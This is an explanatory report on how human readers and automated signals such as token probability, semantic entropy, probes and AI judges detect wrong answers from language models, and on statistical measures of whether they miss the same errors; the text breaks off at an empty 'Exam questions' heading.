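# Do people and automated signals miss the same language model errors?

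## How people and automated signals spot wrong answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes fluent text one word or word-piece at a time, and some of what it writes is false. A person can judge whether an answer is wrong, or a program can compute an automated signal, a score that requires no human judgment and should be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Researchers build these signals mostly so that users know when to trust a model, according to *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which critically examines forty such methods.

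*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a wrong answer. When asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical. Both are mutant forms of the same protein and their names differ by one letter, so a reader who is not a specialist has little reason to doubt the wrong answer. An automated signal can use other evidence, such as the model's answer changing from one attempt to the next.

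Human readers and automated signals can catch errors the other misses if they fail on different answers, but combining them adds little if they tend to miss the same ones. Before measuring how much their misses overlap, it helps to know how each one evaluates an answer.

In this report, an item is a model answer, or one sentence of it, that the experimenter knows to be true or false. A detector is a person or automated signal that accepts or flags an item.

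### Judging by reading and judging by research

A person who judges an answer only by reading it compares it with what they already know, looks for contradictions, and otherwise relies on whether it sounds right. This works for the Sotorasib answer if the reader is an oncologist, but to most other people G12D sounds as plausible as G12C.

People can instead look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid online participants do their own online research to rate single sentences from a chatbot's replies. Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, among other options, and the researchers counted any rating other than "accurate" as a flag. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate, and a claim was accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Raters could also say they could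 not confidently assess the sentence, which the researchers scored as a mistake.

Research takes longer than reading, and its quality depends on what the person finds and how they weigh it. Someone must also decide what is true before the raters can be scored. Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of three people trained in fact-checking. Studies that use trivia or science questions usually compare the model's answer with a reference answer that comes with the question.

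### Token probability

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and the usual fix is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them.

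Suppose a model splits its wrong answer into the tokens "KRAS", "G12" and "D", with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 (the numbers are invented). Their product is 0.34, their length-corrected average, converted back to a probability, is 0.70, and their minimum is 0.40. Each of these is a different signal, and the average hides the only doubt that matters, which is about the last letter. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compares averages with minima. It also computes each score on the "exact answer tokens" alone, meaning the tokens that can't be changed without changing whether the answer is correct. In a sentence naming Hartford as the capital of Connecticut, the exact answer is only "Hartford". *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal, the probability of the answer's first token.

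Token probability is a flawed signal for free-form answers because it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so each can score low even when the model is sure of the fact. A model can also give high probability to a fluent but false answer.

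One way around the phrasing problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sample an answer, then show the model the question, that answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They call the probability the model gives to (A) P(True). In a second version, the prompt also includes five answers sampled from the model for the same question. In their example, about the third president of the United States, the five answers are Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to assess Monroe. Farquhar and colleagues add up to twenty solved examples to the prompt, so their version needs some answers whose truth is already known.

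### Sampling consistency and semantic entropy

Another way to spot wrong answers is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. This works because a model normally picks its tokens with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. If the model has learned a fact firmly, the randomness should change only the wording of its answers, but otherwise it should change the content too.

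The hard part is deciding what counts as agreement. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, handles this in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question. They use ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", though not out of context. Another language model makes the entailment judgements.
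3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each meaning group c and compute the entropy over the groups:

   SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In the full method, p(c) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A counting version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, sets p(c) to the number of answers in the group divided by the number of samples. *HalluScan* (2026) uses this version in its benchmark of detection methods.

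Take five samples on Sotorasib, of which three mean G12C and two mean G12D. Then p(c) is 0.6 and 0.4, and with natural logarithms

SE = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would give the maximum, ln 5, or 1.61. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.67 into 0.42. High entropy means disagreement, so one reverses the sign to get a signal that is lower for wrong answers.

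The semantic entropy of 0.67 is calculated for the question, so it is the same whether the reader sees the correct answer, C, or the wrong one, D. It can indicate that the model is guessing about Sotorasib, but not which guess is right. A simpler measure, the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, is 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question is when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as doubtful. A more worrying failure here is that the method can treat a wrong answer as reliable because the model repeats the same mistake every time.

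Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues break the text into single claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sample three new answers to each question and compute the entropy over those answers plus the original claim. A claim's score is the average entropy across its questions. An earlier method, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), compares the statements in a response directly with other sampled responses to the same prompt.

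### Probes

At each of its layers, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, Orgad and colleagues have the model answer questions with reference answers and mark each response right or wrong. They save the activation at a chosen layer and token for every response, then fit a linear classifier to separate right responses from wrong ones. They choose the layer by how well the classifier does on held-out answers.

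The finished probe is a very small piece of mathematics. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) writes the standard version as

p(wrong) = σ(w · u)

where u is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length learned in training, and w · u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The function σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting the result from one gives a score that is lower for wrong answers.

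What a probe measures depends on which token it reads. At the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, the activation can only reflect whether the model is likely to do well on that question. A probe at the end of the answer, or at the exact answer tokens, can also use what the model wrote. For long texts, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that scores every token as it appears and gives each name or other entity the highest probability of error among its tokens.

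A probe learns from examples, so the reliability of its scores depends on how closely those examples resemble the questions people later ask.

### AI judges

The last kind of signal is a language model's assessment of the answer. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. In a simple scheme covered by *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), the judge labels the answer incorrect (0), uncertain (0.5) or correct (1). P(True) is similar, and that paper discusses both under AI judges, but P(True) fits more naturally with the token probabilities because it is the probability of a token.

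Jain and colleagues trained a more elaborate judge that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains what they imply, and rates each claim and then the whole sentence. They run this procedure 50 times per sentence and discard runs with a faulty format. The most common rating among the remaining runs becomes the verdict, and the share of those runs that gave it becomes the judge's confidence. This confidence score applies sampling consistency to the judge's ratings. If 40 runs remain and 30 of them rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with confidence 0.75.

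A judge model that can search checks an answer roughly as a person researching it would. A judge without search relies on what it learned in training, which may include the misconception that produced the error.

### What access each signal needs

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts signals by the access they require to the model that wrote the answer. An outsider can compute only the signals that their access allows. For example, GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they had to use the counting version of semantic entropy for that model.

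| Signal | Access to the model that wrote the answer | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens it wrote | Nothing |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the tokens "(A)" and "(B)" | A second prompt, and in some versions solved examples |
| Sampling consistency | Its text output only | Several answers per question and a way to compare them |
| Probe | Its internal activations | Answers already marked right or wrong |
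| AI judge | None beyond the answer itself | Another model call, and sometimes a search engine |

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A detector accepts answers that score at or above a threshold and flags the rest. A miss is a wrong answer that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it flags.

Suppose a signal scores eight answers. The four correct ones get 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and the four wrong ones get 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. If the signal accepts answers that score at least 0.60, it accepts the wrong answer at 0.65 (a miss) and flags the correct one at 0.50 (a false alarm). Raising the threshold to 0.70 gives no misses and two false alarms, while lowering it to 0.45 gives two misses and no false alarms.

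No choice of threshold is neutral. Simhi and colleagues pick the one that minimises the number of accepted wrong answers plus the number of flagged correct ones. This rule doesn't help in the example, where all three thresholds give two mistakes, though someone who checks medical answers would surely pick 0.70. The rule also depends on the mix of items. Where wrong answers are rare, accepting them adds little to the total, so the rule gives a lower threshold that lets more errors through. Simhi and colleagues therefore set the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

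Two other measures describe how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones without a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the correct answer scores higher in 13, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The other measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the difference between the average scores of the correct and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation within each group. The averages are 0.70 and 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so d′ is 0.25 / 0.16, or about 1.6.

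An advantage of d′ is that it also works for people who only say yes or no. If we assume that a person's sense of how believable an answer is follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, we can calculate d′ from the percentages of right and wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.1, which is the difference between the two percentages after converting each to a position on the standard bell curve. A trusting reader and a suspicious one can have the same d′ but differ in how believable an answer must be before they accept it.

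Calling a signal "confident" about a wrong answer means only that its score fell on the accept side of a threshold. The example signal is confident about the wrong answer it scored 0.65 if the threshold is 0.60, but not if the threshold is 0.70. A score of 0.65 also need not mean a 65% chance of being right. A signal whose scores match the actual frequencies of correct answers is called calibrated. As Kadavath and colleagues note, the AUC does not depend on calibration, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

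### Two judges on one answer

There are three basic ways to combine a person's judgment with an automated signal. The first is to flag an answer if either one marks it as wrong. Only errors that both miss get through, but the false alarms of both add up. The second is to route answers by confidence. Jain and colleagues keep the AI judge's verdict, whether "accurate" or "inaccurate", when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and have a person decide the remaining items. The third is to combine the two scores, for example by averaging them, and apply a single threshold to the result, so that a very low score from one can outweigh a mildly favorable score from the other.

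## What it means to miss the same errors, and how to measure it

A shared miss is a wrong answer that a person accepts and an automated signal fails to flag. If a reader wrongly believes that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, and the model repeats G12D every time it is asked, both the reader and a consistency check will miss the error.

Dependence is the extent to which one detector's misses predict the other's among wrong answers, beyond what their separate miss rates imply. The number of shared misses does not measure this, because two detectors that each miss many errors will share many misses even if their misses are independent. Measuring dependence requires a verdict from each detector on the same items.

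### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A person accepts 80 of the wrong answers and a signal accepts 70, so their miss rates are 40% and 35%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If the misses are unrelated, the person misses 40% of the 70 wrong answers that the signal misses, which gives 0.40 × 70 = 28 shared misses. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 70. It can't exceed the signal's 70 misses, and it can be 0 because the person's 80 misses and the signal's 70 add up to less than the 200 wrong answers. Suppose the experimenter counts 50 shared misses.

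| | Signal misses | Signal flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Person flags | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The person misses 50 of the 70 errors that the signal missed, or 71%, but only 30 of the 130 that the signal flagged, or 23%. With unrelated misses both rates would be 40%. The correlation of misses puts this into one number:

r = (50 × 100 − 30 × 20) / √(80 × 120 × 70 × 130) = 0.47

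The correlation r is 0 when the overlap is exactly 28. It cannot reach 1 here because the person missed more errors than the signal did. Even if the person missed all 70 errors that the signal missed, r would be 0.90.

### Why the table leaves out the correct answers

The other 800 answers are correct, so the only mistake a detector can make on them is a false alarm. Suppose the person wrongly flags 120 of them and the signal 160, with 24 in common, the number expected if their false alarms were unrelated. The person is then right on 80% of all 1,000 answers and the signal on 77%. These accuracies would be the same whether the two shared no misses or 70, so similar accuracy doesn't show how much their misses overlap.

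Agreement between their verdicts is also a poor guide to whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the misses are unrelated too, with 28 shared. The person and the signal would still give the same verdict on 674 of the 1,000 answers. If each accepted and flagged as many answers as it does now, but at random, they would agree on only 609. The extra agreement arises because both can partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

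In the earlier case of 50 shared misses, the correlation between the two detectors' mistakes is 0.17 over all 1,000 answers, against 0.47 among the wrong answers alone. The pooled figure is lower because there are more false alarms than misses and the two detectors' false alarms are unrelated. If both detectors wrongly flagged the same oddly worded correct answers, the pooled figure would rise even if they shared no more misses.

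Published correlations often pool misses and false alarms. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, which here correspond to wrong answers. They correlated correctness across real and generated images together. No model mistook a real photograph for a fake, but people often did, and those false alarms affect the correlation even though they aren't missed fakes.

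A person and a signal can have correlated confidence without missing the same errors. Both may give higher confidence to answers about famous people than to answers about obscure ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. But they share a miss only when their confidence in a wrong answer is above both thresholds. If all the wrong answers fell below both thresholds, neither would miss any, even if their confidence ranked those answers in the same order.

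### Errors that stand out and errors that read as plausible

The figure of 28 is based on treating all 200 wrong answers as equally hard to spot. In practice some stand out, such as a date in the wrong century, and others look plausible, such as a protein name with one letter changed. Suppose half of the 200 errors are of each kind, and that within each half the two detectors' misses are unrelated.

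| Wrong answers | Number | Person misses | Signal misses | Shared, if unrelated within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand out | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Read as plausible | 100 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 70 | 38 |

The totals for each detector are the same as before, but the expected overlap rises from 28 to 38, so the split accounts for 10 of the 22 shared misses beyond the original 28. This can happen without any connection between the person and the signal, as long as the same answers are hard for both.

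Those shared misses can still cause harm. Both detectors miss 36% of the plausible errors, even though their misses within that group are unrelated by construction. Someone who uses the model only for questions where its errors are plausible faces that 36% rate, whatever the average over all 200.

The remaining 12 shared misses could have several causes, but chance is unlikely to be one. If misses were unrelated within each half, the overlap would vary around 38 with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so 50 is far outside the usual range. With 20 wrong answers instead of 200, an excess of the same proportion could easily be due to chance.

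The split may also be too coarse. Suppose half of the plausible errors get past each detector 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Each detector still misses 60 of the 100, but the expected overlap among them rises to 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.09 = 45, which brings the total to 47. Almost all of the excess overlap disappears, even though neither detector has influenced the other.

Alternatively, the person and the signal may rely on the same faulty source, such as a web page that the person looks up and whose mistake the model learned in training. Or the person may have seen the signal's score before judging, which experimenters can rule out by hiding the score. A shared source is much harder to distinguish from the difficulty of the error itself, since a popular misconception is one reason an error is hard to catch.

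Tan and colleagues' data allow a similar split on real items. All four models missed 38.8% of the generated images, whereas four independent detectors that each caught 44% would all miss only about 9.9%. Much of that gap arises because some generators' images were harder to detect than others'. On average, the four models caught 97.6% of the images from one generator and 5.9% of those from another. Multiplying the four models' miss rates within each generator, then averaging over the six generators, gives an expected shared miss rate of about 29%. Differences between generators therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the gap, but the models still miss the same images more often than those differences explain.

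An estimate of dependence therefore applies to a particular mix of items. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined how consistently people misrecognise the same distorted images. People's errors overlapped much less when the distortion was so severe that they could only guess. For some kinds of distortion, the overlap was slightly higher at moderate difficulty than on nearly clean images, where errors were few. Xu and colleagues also argue that an overlap between people and models means little unless it is compared with the overlap between one person and another. A correlation of 0.47 would look high if the correlation between two people on the same answers were only 0.30, but unremarkable if it were 0.60.

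### Error consistency

The most widely used measure comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people make errors on the same pictures. They record only whether each judge was right or wrong on each item and calculate

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. The chance level is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The correction matters because accurate judges match often without any connection. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will match on at least 81% of items.

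On the 200 wrong answers, the person is right 60% of the time and the signal 65%. They are both right on 100 and both wrong on 50, so c_obs is 0.75. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53, so κ = 0.22 / 0.47 = 0.47, the same as the correlation to two decimals. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) writes κ as twice the covariance between the two judges' correctness, divided by 1 − c_exp. κ is therefore positive only if both judges are wrong on the same items more often than chance predicts.

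*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning. Suppose one judge copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that probability. In the example the miss rates differ slightly, and by the formula for that case, the table is what we would expect if the signal copied the person's verdict on 46% of the wrong answers. A mix of easy and hard errors could produce the same table without any copying.

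κ also has a ceiling that depends on how well the two accuracies match. Suppose a stricter signal misses only 10 of the 200 errors, and the person, who still misses 80, misses all 10 of them. Every error that gets past the signal gets past the person too, which is the worst result possible for anyone relying on the person as a backup. Yet κ is only 0.15. If the signal missed nothing, κ would be 0 whatever the person did. For someone deciding whether to add a human check, the person's miss rate on the signal's misses is the more useful number: 100% here, and 71% in the original table.

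κ is noisy as well. Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of judges and find that even with 400 items the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. They suggest at least 1,000 items per judge, and accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. Since only wrong answers count here, that means 1,000 wrong answers, or 5,000 answers in all if a fifth are wrong. For the 200 errors in the example, a standard large-sample formula puts κ somewhere between 0.34 and 0.59.

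A related measure does not correct for chance. Chauhan uses the share of wrong answers on which two automated signals differ as a sign of how well they complement each other. For the person and the signal above, it would be (30 + 20) / 200 = 0.25, while unrelated misses would give 0.47. Chauhan's values for pairs of signals run from 0.044 to 0.571. A value near zero could mean that two signals miss the same errors, or that both miss nearly everything or almost nothing. Readers need each signal's miss rate to tell which.

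### Measures that look at which mistake each judge made

Error consistency treats all joint errors alike. If one system labels a photograph of a bear as a cat and another labels it as a book, κ counts this as a match because both are wrong. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) give the analogy of an exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding. Their measure, misclassification agreement, applies the κ formula only to joint errors, to measure how well the two systems agree on the wrong label.

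Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler version for multiple-choice questions:

agreement when both err = (questions on which both choose the same wrong option) / (questions on which both are wrong)

This ratio leaves out the questions that both models get right, which would otherwise account for most of the agreement between two good models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

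That baseline assumes that models choose each wrong option equally often. Suppose instead that one of the three attracts 80% of the errors and the others 10% each. Two unrelated models would then agree 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of the time when both err. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that models choose the same wrong options, but weaker evidence that they are similar in any other way. The ratio also ignores how often both models err, so two models with a handful of joint errors can score 100%.

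If a person only accepts or flags answers, their agreement with an AI judge when both err is uninformative, because the only way to misjudge a wrong answer is to accept it. Agreement becomes informative if the person and the AI judge each write down what they think the right answer is. Two judges who both believe an answer such as "G12D" is correct have more in common than two who accept it without looking closely.

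Goel and colleagues combine the chance correction, the choice of wrong option and the models' probabilities in a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as κ, but the observed agreement is the average, over questions, of

Σ P₁(o) × P₂(o)

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. For questions with k options, the chance level is

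c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities each model gives to the correct option. The last term assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so the problem of a tempting option remains.

Comparing probabilities helps when models are nearly undecided. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA's observed agreement for this pair is 0.50. It is only slightly higher, 0.51, for two models that share a top choice but give it very different probabilities, 0.99 and 0.51.

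A drawback of CAPA is that it mixes similarity with certainty. Two identical models that give 0.5 to each of two options on every question have an observed agreement of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.5, so their CAPA is 0. CAPA is also harder to apply to people, because they rarely state probabilities. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA reduces to error consistency if each judge gives only an accept or flag verdict. Tan and colleagues asked people for a confidence rating from 1 to 7 and converted it linearly to a probability between 0.5 and 1. CAPA could use these probabilities, but the result would depend partly on the conversion.

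### The threshold moves the overlap

The number of errors a signal misses depends on its threshold. Suppose that, out of 200 errors, a person misses 80, and the signal misses 30 at a strict threshold and 120 at a lenient one. If the misses are unrelated, the expected overlap is 12 errors at the strict threshold and 48 at the lenient one. Changing the threshold alone can therefore quadruple the number of shared misses. It can also change κ, because the maximum possible κ depends on how closely the two miss rates match.

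Chauhan picks the threshold that maximises the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged. Unlike the rule that minimises total mistakes, this one does not favour leniency when errors are rare, but it still has to be fitted to data. When Chauhan chose the thresholds again using separate parts of the data, the new classification of answers agreed with the original with a κ of 0.70 to 0.96. The overall pattern held, but some answers changed type.

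A sensible threshold for comparing a signal with a person is one at which both raise the same number of false alarms. In the example, the signal would flag 120 of the 800 correct answers, as the person does. Reporting the overlap at two or three other thresholds shows how much it depends on this choice.

### One rater or a majority

Studies often collect several ratings per item and compare the signal with the majority verdict, which may differ from any one person's verdict. In the example where misses are unrelated within each half, one person and the signal share 38 misses and the correlation is 0.21. We can replace that person with the majority verdict of nine people who judge independently and have the same miss rates, 20% on errors that stand out and 60% on plausible ones.

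The majority misses only 2 of the errors that stand out, because at least five of the nine raters would have to miss the same one. But it misses 73 of the plausible errors, because each rater is more likely than not to be fooled. The total falls only from 80 to 75, while the overlap with the signal rises to 44 and the correlation to 0.39. Voting removes the raters' random mistakes and leaves the errors that fool most people, which in this example are also the ones that the signal misses.

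A signal can reasonably be compared with the majority judgment of several raters or with a single rater, but a majority figure should not be used to describe a single user reading a chatbot's answer. The result may also vary a lot depending on which rater is chosen. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the error consistency between pairs of people judging the same images ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49. Calculating κ between the signal and each rater, then reporting the average and the spread, shows this variation.

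### When people decide what counts as an error

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers are wrong. When people provide the reference labels, an error that every labeller misses is recorded as a correct answer. People in the study are likely to miss these errors too.

Suppose all the labellers mistake 20 of the 200 wrong answers for correct ones. The person also accepts all 20, while the signal accepts 15 and flags 5. The recorded table then has 180 wrong answers, with 60 missed by the person, 55 by the signal and 35 by both. Recorded shared misses fall from 50 to 35, but the correlation falls only from 0.47 to 0.43. The study also counts the signal's 5 correct flags as false alarms, which makes the signal look worse for catching errors the person missed.

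Better labellers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Jain and colleagues treat the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. These fact-checkers will catch errors that ordinary raters miss, but they may search the same web pages. The problem also occurs when a model supplies the labels. Kim and colleagues scored models against one model's answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the reference model, because it marked an incorrect answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for questions that the reference model got wrong.

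Noise in human labels can also make models' errors seem to overlap more than they do. For a task in which models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, Kim and colleagues defined each model's error as its rating minus a human rating, while noting that such ratings are subjective. If the human rating is too high, every model's measured error on that résumé shifts down by the same amount. Suppose two models and the human rater make independent errors of equal variance. The models' measured errors will then correlate at 0.5. Human labels that miss the same errors that people miss have a different effect, which is to hide the overlap between people and models.

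The safest references don't depend on anyone's opinion of the item. Tan and colleagues know which images are fake because they generated them. For text, an experimenter can change a name or a date in a correct answer, so the error is known from the start. But planted errors are not the ones a model makes by itself. A signal such as sampling consistency may easily detect a planted date because the model's other answers contradict it. It may still miss a false date that the model repeats every time.

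## Whether models are unsure where people are unsure

In the invented example of 200 errors, the person and the signal shared more misses than expected by chance, partly because the same answers were hard for both. Researchers have used exam questions, quizzes and opinion polls to compare what people and models find hard. Nearly all of this work measures how hard a question is to answer, but shared misses depend on how hard it is to notice that a particular answer is wrong.

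### Hard to answer and hard to check

People may accept a wrong answer even to a fairly easy question. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) includes a quiz question asking for the portable lighting device, often used for camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". The answer is "lantern", and 67% of the players of a Japanese quiz app got it right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, often answers "torch". Readers might accept that answer because a torch is a portable light too, but Sugiura and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge it.

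Another of their questions asks how many of the 50 US states have a coastline. Few people could answer it without a map, but anyone would reject an answer of 60. An answer of 22 is much harder to reject, because the reader would have to count the states on the ocean (there are 23). The same question can therefore have both obvious and plausible wrong answers.

Multiple-choice questions, which most of the studies use, fall somewhere in between. A student who sees "G12C" next to "G12D" knows that the last letter matters, but someone reading a chatbot's reply sees only one of them.

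### How similar uncertainty could reduce shared misses

Suppose a model answers the coastline question three times, with 22, 23 and 25. A reader who sees only the 22 can't judge it, but a consistency check flags it because the answers disagree. The model and the reader are unsure about the same question, so the signal compensates for the reader's uncertainty.

Suppose someone asks what year a small town's bridge opened, and the only web page about the bridge has the wrong year. A model that learned the year from that page may repeat it on every attempt, in which case a consistency check won't detect the error. The reader, who doesn't know when the bridge opened, also misses it.

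The difference can be large even if each detector's miss rate stays the same. Take 200 wrong answers, half on topics the reader knows and half on topics the reader doesn't. The reader misses 10 of the errors on familiar topics and 70 of the errors on unfamiliar ones. Either signal below misses 70 errors in total, and within each half its misses are unrelated to the reader's. (The numbers are invented.)

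| Signal | Misses on familiar topics (of 100) | Misses on unfamiliar topics (of 100) | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure where the reader is unsure | 50 | 20 | 5 + 14 = 19 |
| Sure where the reader is ignorant | 20 | 50 | 2 + 35 = 37 |

Similar uncertainty brings the overlap below the 28 expected if the misses were unrelated across all 200 errors, and opposite uncertainty pushes it above.

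This result assumes that readers accept what they can't judge. A warier reader who flags most answers on unfamiliar topics might miss only 10 errors in each half. That reader would share 7 misses with either signal, but would also flag many correct answers. The result also assumes that the misses within each half are unrelated. If people and models share misconceptions, both will be confidently wrong on the familiar topics, and similar uncertainty won't help there.

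Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* that models could be easier to work with if they are unsure where people are unsure, but that people and models could make up for each other's weaknesses if they are unsure about different things. The second suggestion makes sense for answering questions, since a model is useful when it is sure and right about things people don't know. For catching the model's errors, the table suggests the opposite.

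### Disagreement among people and uncertainty in models

Moore and several co-authors have published three comparisons of human and model uncertainty on the same questions. The earliest, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025), used 38 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers chose questions without a correct answer so that differences in knowledge between people and models would not affect the comparison. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy of the shares of respondents who picked each option.

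They compared human entropy with eight uncertainty measures computed from Llama and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. Three of the measures had a correlation of 0.3 or more with human entropy in most of the models. Entropy over the model's ten most likely next tokens matched people best, though less well in the larger models. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 38 questions. With that many, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.57.

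*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 opinion questions from the Roper Center's archive of US polls. Several measures of model entropy correlated at 0.5 or more with the entropy of people's answers in every model. Yet the models' favourite answers matched the most popular human answer only 27% to 43% of the time, when guessing would give about 26.5%. A model can apparently be unsure on the questions that divide people even if its favourite answers often differ from theirs.

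Some of that correlation may come from the number of options. Six options allow a higher entropy than two for both people and models, so their entropies can correlate simply because some questions have more options than others. The 2026 study by Moore and colleagues normalised the entropy, which should remove most of this effect, and found consistent but very weak correlations on 8,724 opinion questions. The two studies also used different questions and models, so normalisation may not fully explain the difference in their results.

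The 2026 study also includes factual questions, which are closer to the problem of catching errors. It compares 30 open-weight model versions of 1 to 13 billion parameters with older adults who had answered 421 general-knowledge questions. When the models and the people chose among four options, the correlations were weak to moderate. They were lower for models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests. Chatbots get this training, so the models people use may be less similar to people.

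Almost no measure of the model's uncertainty correlated with the human measure when the same questions had no answer options, which is the more realistic format for a chatbot. This result is hard to interpret because Moore and colleagues also changed the human measure, from how much people disagreed to how long they took to answer. Response time had matched model uncertainty only sporadically on the multiple-choice version.

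Moore and colleagues predicted human uncertainty better from a model's activations than from its output probabilities. They trained linear regressions on the activations to predict how divided people were on each question, measured as human entropy. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the predictions correlated with human entropy at about 0.6 on held-out questions, while the best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.32. A probe for wrong answers still might not flag the questions people find hard, since it may rely on other features of the activations.

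All three studies mostly measure disagreement within a group, and a group can be evenly divided while each member feels certain. On a factual question, an even split at least means that many people are wrong. But it doesn't show whether those people would have accepted a wrong answer from a model or checked it.

### Exam questions

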